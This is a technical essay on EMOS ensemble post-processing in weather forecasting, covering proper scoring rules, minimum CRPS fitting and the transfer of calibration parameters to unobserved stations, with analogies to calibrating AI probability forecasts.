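# Transferring the calibration of AI probability forecasts to task domains without labelled outcomes: what EMOS weather post-processing offers

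## Calibration, ensembles and the problem of missing outcomes

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to something the forecaster does not yet know, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or an 80% chance that an answer from a large language model (LLM) is correct. Meteorologists have worked with such forecasts for decades. AI systems now produce them too, for elections, prices and the quality of other AI systems' work. In both fields the raw probabilities often contain systematic errors, and it is better to correct them before use.

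*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) proposed what is now a standard correction for weather forecasts, known as ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). EMOS is a regression with a few parameters, fitted to past forecasts and the weather that followed. Meteorologists have since applied the fitted parameters at places with no weather station, and therefore no observations to fit to. AI forecasting has a similar gap. Right answers exist for only some kinds of question, and a correction learned on those may not hold for the rest.

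### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 70 LLM forecasters, uses the word in the same sense as meteorologists do. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, whatever the outcome.

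The table below gives an invented example in which three forecasters face the same 40 yes-or-no questions. Twelve of the events happen, so the base rate (the share of events that happen) is 30%. The last column shows the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.09 |
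| | 10% | 30 | 3 | 10% | |
| Base-rate | 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Hedging | 70% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.13 |
| | 30% | 30 | 3 | 10% | |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because hearing "30%" forty times doesn't help anyone decide which of the 40 events to prepare for. Its forecasts lack sharpness, or concentration, which for yes-or-no questions means how close they come to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximum sharpness subject to calibration. They also note that sharpness can be computed from the forecasts alone, while calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. This distinction matters a great deal when outcomes are missing.

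The same problem arises when forecasting a number, such as a temperature. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around a mean that changed from case to case. An ideal forecaster knew the mean every time. A "climatological" forecaster, the counterpart of the base-rate forecaster, knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and issued that same wide distribution every time. The usual check, a histogram of where the outcomes fall within the forecast distributions, was flat for both, as it should be for calibrated forecasts. It was also flat for a forecaster whose forecasts were each biased high or low at random, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the forecasts are pooled. In the same way, an AI system can look calibrated across all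 subjects together while being overconfident in some and underconfident in others.

### The Brier score and the CRPS

The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of questions it is the average of these values. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the table, the hedging forecaster is off by 20 percentage points on every question but still scores 0.13, which is better than the calibrated base-rate forecaster's 0.21. Peng and colleagues warn more generally that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score.

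Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. To see why it works, suppose an event has probability q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only at p = q, so the true probability has a better expected score than any other forecast. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. With q = 0.7, a forecaster who honestly says 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while one who says 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Propriety matters as much for fitting corrections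 as for encouraging honest forecasts, because an analyst who tunes a correction to minimise an improper score will end up with parameters that push forecasts away from the true frequencies.

For a number the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity turns out to be at most x. Every threshold x then poses a yes-or-no question ("will it be at most 12 degrees?") with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

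CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The result comes in the units of the quantity itself, and for a forecast that names a single value it reduces to the absolute error. Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, in the form of a normal distribution. If the temperature turns out to be 14, the CRPS is 2.9 degrees, against 4.0 for a bare "10 degrees". If it turns out to be exactly 10, the cautious forecast pays about 0.5 for its caution and the bare one pays nothing.

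Applied to a yes-or-no event, the CRPS is the Brier score. The outcome is then 0 or 1, and F(x) is 0 below 0, 1 − p between 0 and 1, and 1 from there on. Forecast and outcome can differ only between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the indicator is 0 on that stretch and the integral equals (1 − p)². If it does not, the indicator is 1 and the integral equals p². Both are (p − y)². A method that meteorologists fit by minimising the CRPS therefore has a natural yes-or-no version, fitted by minimising the Brier score. (Gneiting and Raftery flip the sign of both scores so that higher is better; most recent work does not.)

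### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of several forecasts of the same quantity. In meteorology, these forecasts usually come from repeated runs of a weather model, which computes the future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. Because that estimate is imperfect, forecasters start the model from several slightly different estimates. The ensemble in the original EMOS study had five members, produced by running one model from five estimates that three weather centres had prepared. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of 50 members.

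There are two ways to build an AI ensemble. The first is to put the same question to one system repeatedly, since its output varies from run to run. The AIA Forecaster from Bridgewater AIA Labs, for example, runs ten agents per question, each of which searches the news independently and returns a probability. The second is to use several different models, either to forecast an event or to judge another model's answer.

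Averaging the members helps for a reason that is pure arithmetic. For any question,

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean + variance of the members.

The mean's Brier score can therefore never be worse than the members' average score, and the difference is exactly the variance of their forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while choosing 0% or 100% at random scores 0.5 on average. On a set of real questions, the paper reports a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. By the identity above, that gain implies that the runs typically lay six or seven percentage points from their mean.

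Combining forecasts gains little when the ensemble members agree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test on 104 football matches, seven leading models gave largely overlapping forecasts, and their mean improved on the average member by only 0.0047. Well-chosen members with learned weights can do more. In 11 of the 16 groups that Peng and colleagues compared, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. But with 1,121 pairs to examine, this shows only that good pairings can do so, and a typical pair may not.

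Averaging forecasts does not guarantee calibration, because the mean keeps any bias that all the members share. Alur and colleagues found that LLMs give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. Averaging more runs of the same model makes the forecast more stable but does not remove this bias.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose two calibrated models each give an 80% chance to an event with a base rate of 50%, based on independent evidence. Each model's evidence favours the event by 4 to 1. Together the evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which implies a probability of 94%, but the average stays at 80%. For forecasts of numbers, Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a weighted average of two calibrated distributions is uncalibrated except in trivial cases. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) takes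 this result as a starting point.

An ensemble can also be too narrow, with members that agree more closely than their accuracy warrants, and weather ensembles usually are. Fifty members divide the temperature scale into 51 intervals. If the ensemble were calibrated, the observed temperature would be equally likely to fall in any of them, so it would lie between the coldest and warmest members 49 times in 51, or 96% of the time. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, found that for two-day ECMWF forecasts in Germany the figure was about 58% at one group of stations and 61% at another.

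Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models made the same mistakes on the same items, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

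### Correction after the fact

Biases of this sort are regular, so they can be corrected. The hedging forecaster in the table says 70% when the true probability is 90%, and 30% when it is 10%. Someone who knows this can replace 70% with 90% and 30% with 10%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09 without any new insight into the events. In practice the correction is a smooth curve with one or two parameters, such as Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks the forecasts on the log-odds scale. EMOS does the equivalent for forecasts of numerical quantities, adjusting both the centre and the width of the forecast distribution.

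Correcting the forecasts requires knowing how often the events happen. Ten forecasts of 70% and thirty of 30% look the same whether nine of the ten events happen or seven do, and if seven do, the forecasts may need no correction. Only outcomes can distinguish the two cases, and it takes a fair number of them, because even if 70% were the right figure, nine or more of the ten events would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Lakatos trained the station-by-station version of EMOS on 450 days of past forecasts and temperatures. She notes that correction methods generally need such observations and so cannot produce calibrated forecasts where there are none.

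For AI forecasts, the counterpart of a weather station is a domain, a family of questions that share a subject, format or source. A domain is unlabelled when it has forecasts but no known outcomes or correct answers, which can happen because the answers lie in the future. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of forecasting questions that resolve in 2028, and nobody can compute a Brier score on it until then. Older questions with known answers are an imperfect substitute, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data and some subjects have no suitable history to draw on. The paper's example is a question about pandemics posed before 2020. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work are an extreme case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,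 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among that field's main weaknesses.

In other domains, the answer may be obtainable in principle, but no expert has graded the work. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange websites for at least two years, and used AI "validators" to screen answers proposed by other models. Testing the validators required correct answers, which these questions lacked by design, and having experts assess every verdict would have been expensive and hard to scale. They instead measured the validators on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and checked on 30 further questions with accepted answers that the results carried over. They thus transferred a choice of validator, rather than a numerical correction, from a labelled domain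 to an unlabelled one.

### What would count as success

The question is whether correction parameters fitted in domains with known outcomes improve forecasts in a domain without known outcomes. A modest standard for improvement is that the corrected forecasts score better than the raw ones. A more demanding standard is that they score as well as forecasts corrected by a local fit, meaning a correction fitted to ample outcomes from the domain itself.

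Both standards fit on one scale, in the manner of the skill scores that meteorologists use:

share of the gap closed = (raw score − transferred score) / (raw score − local score).

A value of 0 means the transfer changed nothing, and 1 means it did as well as a local fit. If a correction learned elsewhere moves the hedging forecaster's 70% forecasts to 80% and the 30% forecasts to 20%, the Brier score falls from 0.13 to 0.10. The local fit scores 0.09, so the transfer has closed three quarters of the gap. It clearly meets the modest standard and falls short of the demanding one, though the result would still be good for many purposes.

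Transferring a correction can also make forecasts worse. If the same forecasts of 70% and 30% are already calibrated in the new domain, their Brier score is 0.21. The correction that was exactly right for the hedging forecaster moves them to 90% and 10% and raises the score to 0.25, which is no better than forecasting 50% every time. The corrected forecasts are sharper and look more impressive, and without labelled outcomes nobody would see that they had become less accurate.

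Neither standard can be checked in a domain with no outcomes, because every score in the formula requires them. Researchers work around this by withholding outcomes they do have. Lakatos trained on 69 of the 99 German temperature stations in her study, treated the other 30 as if they had no instruments, and used their observations only to score the forecasts.

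## How EMOS turns an ensemble into a calibrated distribution

An ensemble is a list of numbers, but calculating the chance of frost requires a probability distribution over temperatures. A simple way to get one is to use a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. That curve inherits any bias the members share, and it is usually too narrow. EMOS keeps the bell curve but corrects both faults.

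### The model

Call the member forecasts X₁ to Xₘ and their variance S². The forecast distribution that Gneiting and colleagues proposed is

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²),

a normal distribution with the first expression as its mean and the second as its variance. The intercept a removes a constant bias, such as that of a weather model that always runs half a degree too cold. The weights b₁ to bₘ give more influence to the more useful members, and they also correct a bias that grows with the temperature itself. The coefficient d stretches or shrinks the ensemble variance, and c adds a fixed amount for errors that never show up as disagreement among the members. Neither c nor d may be negative. A large and perfect ensemble would need no correction, so a and c would be 0, d would be 1, and the weights would be equal and add up to 1.

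Ordinary regression also gives a mean and a variance, but its variance is the same every day. In EMOS, the term dS² lets the variance change with the ensemble spread. If the spread is unrelated to the forecast error, the fit moves d towards zero and EMOS reduces to ordinary regression. An uninformative spread therefore does little harm, provided there is enough training data to estimate d well.

Separate weights make sense when each member can be identified from one forecast to the next. In the 2005 study, three of the five members started from estimates by the same American weather centre, and their forecasts correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. It is hard to estimate separate regression weights for members this similar. For 25 May 2000, the three members received weights of 0.38, −0.16 and 0.01. A negative weight means that a higher forecast from that member lowers the combined forecast, which is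 hard to justify physically. Gneiting and colleagues therefore also tried EMOS⁺, a variant that does not allow negative weights. On that day it dropped two of the three members, and over the whole test it was as accurate as the original.

Many ensembles come from random perturbations, so that member 7 today has nothing in common with member 7 tomorrow. The members are then interchangeable and only their mean matters. Lakatos uses this form for temperature:

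mean = a + b² × (ensemble mean), standard deviation = c² + d² S.

The multipliers are squared only to keep them from becoming negative. This version sets the standard deviation, whereas the original sets the variance, so values of c and d from one cannot be used in the other. Repeated samples from one AI model are interchangeable in the same sense, but judges built on different models are not.

### A worked example

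As an invented example, suppose the ensemble mean is 12 °C, S is 1.0 °C, and fitting to past data gave a = 0.5, b² = 0.95, c² = 1.0 and d² = 0.6. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.9 °C, and the corrected standard deviation is 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.6 °C.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

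where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z and φ(z) is its density. If the temperature turns out to be 14 °C, z is 2 for the raw forecast and 1.31 for the corrected one.

| | Raw ensemble as a normal distribution | After EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 12.0 and 1.0 °C | 11.9 and 1.6 °C |
| 90% interval | 10.4 to 13.6 °C | 9.3 to 14.5 °C |
| CRPS if 14 °C is observed | 1.45 | 1.34 |
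| CRPS if 12 °C is observed | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Average CRPS if the EMOS distribution is exactly right | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The observed 14 °C lies outside the raw 90% interval and inside the corrected one. The correction moved the mean slightly the wrong way, so the improvement came entirely from the extra width. That width makes the score worse on days when the raw forecast is close. In this example, the raw forecast scores better whenever the temperature falls between about 11.1 and 13.3 °C, which happens half the time even if the EMOS distribution is exactly right. The correction improves the score by only about 4% on average, which is too little to detect from a handful of days.

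The corrected distribution also widens as the ensemble spread S grows, but by less than S does. Its standard deviation would be 1.3 °C with S = 0.5 and 2.2 °C with S = 2.0.

### Fitting by minimum CRPS

An analyst chooses trial values for the parameters, computes the forecast distribution for each past case, scores it with the closed formula and averages the scores. A numerical optimiser then adjusts the values until the average stops falling. Gneiting and colleagues introduced this procedure as minimum CRPS estimation. They warn that the optimiser may miss the best solution and that the result can depend on the starting values, although values based on past experience usually work.

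The training set is often a rolling window of the most recent days with known outcomes. A short window adapts quickly to the seasons but gives noisy estimates. When Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days for sea level pressure, errors fell sharply up to 30 days, stayed level until about 45, and then rose slowly. They chose 40 days using the same 39 test days on which they later scored the method. This makes the method look better than it is, but the level errors between 30 and 45 days suggest the effect is small. Other researchers prefer long archives. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) fits EMOS to the entire training archive, on the grounds that the benefit of more data often outweighs the drawback of a changing weather model.

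The classical alternative to minimum CRPS is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. It amounts to minimising another proper score, the logarithmic score, which for a normal distribution is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The logarithmic score penalises large misses more heavily than the CRPS does. If z rises from 2 to 5, the CRPS roughly triples, while the squared term in the logarithmic score rises from 2 to 12.5. A few large misses can therefore push a maximum likelihood fit towards wider distributions. For temperature in the 2005 data, intervals meant to cover 66.7% of observations covered 72.7% under maximum likelihood and 68.6% under minimum CRPS. The minimum CRPS intervals were half a degree narrower, though the CRPS of the two fits differed by less than 1%.

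Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, traced such differences to the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Both methods should give nearly the same parameters if the assumed distribution is right. At 11 stations in central Europe they disagreed under a normal distribution, because real temperature errors have heavier tails, meaning that large misses are more frequent. With a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t), the disagreement almost vanished and the forecasts improved. A gap between the two fits is therefore a useful warning that the assumed shape is wrong. In simulations with the correct distribution, maximum likelihood was slightly more precise.

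When no available setting is exactly right, minimum CRPS may lean towards overconfidence, so its narrower intervals are not always a merit. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that a forecast with the right centre and half the right variance has a better expected CRPS than one with the right centre and double the right variance. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score ranks these two forecasts the other way round.

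### How well spread predicts error

The coefficient d is useful only if the members disagree more on days when their mean is further off. Meteorologists call this the spread-error relationship and often measure it by the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean. For sea level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000, Gneiting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

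These figures look modest, but Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, pointed out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation. A short calculation shows how low the ceiling is. Suppose each day's error is normal with mean zero, and the ensemble variance is exactly its variance. Let k be the standard deviation of that variance from day to day, divided by its average. The correlation is then

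k / √(2 + 3k²).

The correlation is 0.30 for k = 0.5 and 0.45 for k = 1, and it cannot exceed 0.58. Even a perfectly known variance gives only the typical size of an error, and a single error may be small by luck on a very uncertain day. A correlation of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean the ensemble is poor. The formula also supports another of Whitaker and Loughe's points, that the correlation should be larger where spread varies more from day to day. They expected spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

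The strength of the relationship can also change over time. In the 40-day window before 25 May 2000, the correlation was only 0.11 and the fitted d was 0.00, so disagreement among the members had no effect on the width of the EMOS interval. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five members for that forecast ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The EMOS interval with the same nominal probability was much narrower, from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, and the observed pressure fell inside it.

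However, spread may be informative even when d is small. Over the test period, d was mostly negligible in plain EMOS but mostly above zero in EMOS⁺, which discarded the near-duplicate members. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that such duplicates can hide a real relationship between spread and forecast error.

Another check compares the average ensemble variance with the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) notes that the usual interpretation of this check assumes bias contributes almost nothing to the error. An ensemble with the right spread and a constant bias of one degree would look too narrow, although it only needs shifting. EMOS makes this misdiagnosis less likely by fitting the centre and the width together.

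### The 2005 test

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts of sea level pressure and surface temperature over the northwestern United States and British Columbia. The University of Washington ran the ensemble on 102 days between January and June 2000, which yielded 16,015 pressure and 56,489 temperature observations. The test covered 39 days between 24 April and 30 June. For each day and variable, they used one set of parameters for the whole region.

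EMOS was compared with the raw ensemble and with a bias-corrected ensemble, in which each member had its own linear correction but nothing adjusted the spread. The range of a calibrated five-member ensemble should contain four out of six observations, so the target coverage was 66.7%.

| | Raw ensemble | Bias-corrected ensemble | EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure (millibars)** | | | |
| Root-mean-square error of the mean | 2.73 | 2.69 | 2.48 |
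| CRPS | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.39 |
| Coverage (target 66.7%) | 53.9% | 40.7% | 65.9% |
| Average interval width | 3.93 | 2.77 | 4.71 |
| **Temperature (°C)** | | | |
| Root-mean-square error of the mean | 3.18 | 2.95 | 2.91 |
| CRPS | 2.07 | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Coverage (target 66.7%) | 28.7% | 31.1% | 68.6% |
| Average interval width | 2.55 | 2.44 | 5.43 |

Compared with the bias-corrected ensemble, EMOS lowered the root-mean-square error of pressure forecasts by 8% and their CRPS by 16%. (The paper's abstract gives 9% instead of 8%, but in the paper's table 9% is the reduction relative to the raw ensemble.) For temperature, the error of the mean forecast fell by barely 1%, but the CRPS fell by 15%. Almost all of that CRPS improvement came from making the distribution wide enough. Correcting bias alone made the pressure forecasts less calibrated, because it pulled the members closer together and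 left more observations outside their range.

In 28% of the pressure forecasts, the EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the raw members, so EMOS did not simply widen every forecast. But the evidence comes from one region and 39 days in one spring. Pressure errors at neighbouring stations are also far from independent, so the thousands of observations amount to far fewer separate tests.

### Wind, rain and other quantities

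A normal distribution would give some probability to negative wind speeds, so for wind, forecasters often use a truncated normal distribution, which cuts the bell curve off at zero and rescales the rest. Log-normal and generalized extreme value distributions, which allow for a long upper tail, are alternatives. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) used a generalized extreme value distribution for rain over northern tropical Africa. The parameters are still simple functions of the ensemble, with coefficients fitted to past data. The CRPS also has closed formulas for the usual wind and rain distributions, as *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) notes, so fitting remains fast.

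EMOS can be applied without knowing how the ensemble was produced. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) applied the truncated normal version to wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model and its newer AI model at 9,246 stations worldwide. Both raw ensembles were much too narrow, and both had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from the 50 most recent observations at the station. After EMOS, both were significantly better than that baseline up to 11 days ahead. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and EMOS removed most of that gap. This is encouraging for other kinds of ensemble, though the AI model still predicts a physical quantity and its members still come from perturbed starting conditions.

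### Few parameters and a rigid form

With interchangeable members, EMOS has four parameters, which can be estimated from a modest record. Kocsis and Baran could fit each station separately on 60 days of data, but 30 days gave unstable fits for forecasts more than ten days ahead. A few extreme winds could also distort the 60-day estimates. Kocsis and Baran fixed this by adding a penalty on large parameters. They also tried quantile regression, which estimates many points of the distribution separately and assumes no particular shape. It has far more parameters, so they had to pool data from groups of similar stations to fit it.

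EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression for forecasts up to a week ahead, and the difference was significant for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated overall and performed better at the lowest wind speeds. Neural networks need even more data. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) trained their main networks on a full year of data from 122 stations combined.

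Pooling stations also shortens the record that EMOS needs, which let the rainfall study use 20-day windows. But Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, note that a single set of coefficients cannot correct errors specific to one location.

The small number of parameters also limits what EMOS can correct. It cannot fit a nonlinear relationship, and the assumed distribution determines the tails, which can matter a lot for rare events. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) applied EMOS with a normal distribution to daily maximum temperature forecasts from WeatherNext 2, a machine-learned weather model with 64 members. The CRPS improved from 0.964 to 0.687 °C, but the probabilities of exceeding the local record for the month remained miscalibrated. The raw forecasts predicted such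 events 0.37 times as often as they occurred, and the corrected forecasts predicted them almost twice as often as they occurred.

The result was worse for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, whose raw forecasts predicted records at 1.09 times the observed rate. EMOS raised that ratio to 2.81. It improved the CRPS but worsened the Brier score for the record event. Wang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the normal tails from that of the fitted mean and variance. For WeatherNext 2, a further correction fitted to the record event brought the ratio to 0.97 and improved the Brier score, but it corrected the forecast only for that yes-or-no question.

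## Carrying EMOS parameters to stations without observations

The weather model's grid covers the whole region, so the model supplies an ensemble even for places without a weather station. Forecasters can correct that ensemble with EMOS parameters fitted at stations elsewhere. How well this works depends on which stations they choose and what they transfer.

### Local, pooled and semi-local fitting

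A local fit estimates the parameters from the past forecasts and observations of a single station. A pooled fit, which meteorologists call regional or global, combines data from all stations and gives every station the same parameters. A semi-local fit combines only data from stations that resemble each other.

A local fit can account for the peculiarities of one site, such as a valley floor that gets colder at night than the weather model predicts, while a pooled fit uses the same parameters for a summit and a harbour. But a station provides only one observation a day for a given forecast time, so a local fit needs a much longer record than a pooled one.

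*Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models* (Lerch and Baran, 2017) compared pooled, local and semi-local fits on 18-hour wind forecasts for 1,738 stations, mostly in Europe, with only 161 days of data. The CRPS was 1.058 m/s for the raw ensemble, 0.957 for the pooled fit, 0.790 for the local fit and 0.766 for the best semi-local fit, which trained each station on its own data plus those of the two stations with the most similar observed winds and forecast errors. The local fit had too little data to be stable, and in about 0.1% of cases Lerch and Baran had to replace absurd parameter values with earlier ones.

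These scores do not show how the method would perform at an unobserved site, because every station's own observations were in its training set. They do suggest a difficulty, since the grouping worked best when it used information that an unobserved station lacks. When Lerch and Baran judged similarity by the ensemble mean and spread alone, the CRPS was 0.874, practically the same as for taking the nearest stations on the map (0.873).

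### Applying the pooled parameters

The simplest way to correct forecasts at an unobserved site is to use parameters fitted to all the observed stations together. With a few parameters and hundreds of stations, no single station has much influence on the fit. Corrected forecasts at a new station should therefore be about as good as those at the stations used in the fit, provided the new station is similar to them.

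In *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature*, Scheuerer and Büermann (2014) fitted pooled EMOS to 404 stations in Germany and scored it at 100 of them and at 100 held-out stations. The CRPS was 0.950 °C at the training stations and 0.951 °C at the held-out ones, compared with about 1.25 °C for the raw ensemble at both.

The average does not show errors at individual sites, though. The pooled intervals were meant to contain 81% of observations. At two held-out stations, they contained 83.8% at Nienburg, on the flat North German Plain, but only 73.7% at Rosenheim, in the foothills of the Alps. Temperature is harder to forecast near mountains, but the pooled intervals were about equally wide at both stations.

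### Joining the most similar cluster

In *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models*, Baran and Lakatos (2024) proposed giving an unobserved station the parameters of a group of stations. The steps below use the settings that Lakatos later chose for temperature in Germany, with 69 observed stations.

1. For each observed station, list the ensemble mean and the ensemble spread on each of the last 30 days, and rescale the two series. This gives 60 numbers per station.
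2. Sort the stations into eight clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each station to the nearest of eight centres, moves each centre to the average of its stations, and repeats both moves until nothing changes.
3. Fit one set of EMOS parameters per cluster, using the forecasts and observations of its stations over the same 30 days.
4. Compute the same 60 numbers for the unobserved station. They come from the forecasts alone, so no observations are necessary.
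5. Find the cluster centre closest to the unobserved station, and apply that cluster's parameters to the station's own ensemble.

The forecaster repeats these steps every day, so a station may change cluster. A cluster has about nine stations on average, which gives about 260 training cases, compared with 2,070 for the pooled fit. The procedure is the same as the pooled fit when there is only one cluster, but when each station is its own cluster, the unobserved site is given the local parameters of the station whose recent forecasts are most similar to its own.

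The comparison in step 5 runs day by day. Suppose the forecast winds on three successive days were 2, 8 and 5 m/s at an unobserved site, 2, 9 and 4 m/s at station A, and 9, 2 and 4 m/s at station B. A and B have the same distribution of winds, but the site's distance from A is 1.4 and its distance from B is 9.3. Two stations therefore count as similar when they get the same weather on the same days, which mostly means they are neighbours. This probably explains why similarity by ensemble mean and spread did no better than geographic distance for Lerch and Baran, who also compared stations day by day. The day-by-day comparison also requires a shared calendar, which separate domains of AI questions usually lack.

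Baran and Lakatos also tried features without dates, describing each station by the quantiles of its recent forecasts. A and B have identical quantiles. Assigning unobserved stations by the dated series gave better forecasts than assigning them by quantiles.

Their test covered wind at 674 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia, one to ten days ahead, over three years. They trained on 506 randomly chosen stations and held out the other 168. With 20 clusters and a 60-day window, the clustered parameters improved the CRPS at held-out stations by 2.3% to 6% over the pooled ones, depending on lead time. The improvement at the training stations was 3% to 6.7%, so most of it carried over to the held-out stations.

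The ranking of the other methods changed completely at the held-out stations. At the training stations, the local fit was best overall, closely followed by clusters based on observed winds and forecast errors. At the held-out stations, the local parameters were the worst of all the EMOS versions, and the observation-based clusters did significantly worse than the forecast-based ones. This is probably because clusters built on errors group stations by how their forecasts go wrong, and a new station's group can't be identified from its forecasts. Assigning a station to the wrong group also does more harm when the groups differ more.

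Choosing a cluster by geographical distance also did consistently worse than choosing one by forecasts. Distance was slightly better only for copying local parameters from the nearest station, and only for forecasts a few days ahead.

Even the best of these forecasts were far from calibrated. After pooled or forecast-based clustered correction, intervals meant to contain 96% of observations contained around 74% at the training stations and about four percentage points fewer at the held-out ones. The raw ensemble's coverage rose from 38% to 70% as lead time increased. With transferred local parameters, coverage at held-out stations was lower than the raw ensemble's from day six onward. Every EMOS version still had a better CRPS than the raw ensemble.

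### Interpolating between stations

Another approach is to interpolate the correction between stations. If the correction varies smoothly from place to place, its value at an unobserved site should be close to its values at nearby stations. Scheuerer and Büermann treated the correction as a Gaussian random field, a random surface on which nearby points tend to have similar heights. Kriging, the standard interpolation method for such surfaces, estimates the height at any point as a weighted average of the known heights and also gives the likely error of that estimate.

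They did not interpolate the regression coefficients. They rewrote EMOS so that the local part of the correction consists of two quantities with a plain meaning, the site's recent average temperature and the recent size of its forecast errors. The mean of the forecast distribution is

(recent average temperature at the site) + b₁(X₁ − X̄₁) + … + bₘ(Xₘ − X̄ₘ),

where X₁ to Xₘ are the ensemble members and X̄₁ to X̄ₘ are their own recent averages at that site. The weights b₁ to bₘ are pooled. As an invented example with one member, suppose the model forecasts 11 °C where it has recently averaged 8 °C, and b is 0.9. If kriging puts the site's true recent average at 6 °C, the corrected forecast is 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 °C. The model's constant bias of two degrees disappears without anyone having measured it at the site.

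At the 100 held-out stations, this version had a CRPS of 0.937 °C, against 0.951 °C for pooled EMOS. At the training stations, where the local averages were known, it scored 0.903 °C against 0.950 °C. Less than a third of the advantage over pooling therefore remained when the averages had to be interpolated. The intervals still varied with location, and at held-out Nienburg and Rosenheim, the intervals meant to contain 81% of observations contained 80.0% and 79.2%.

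Scheuerer and Büermann also added the kriging error to the forecast variance, so the average 81% interval was 4.03 °C wide at held-out stations and 3.83 °C at training stations. Widening the forecast is sensible for any transferred correction, because a correction that is partly guessed is less certain than one that has been measured.

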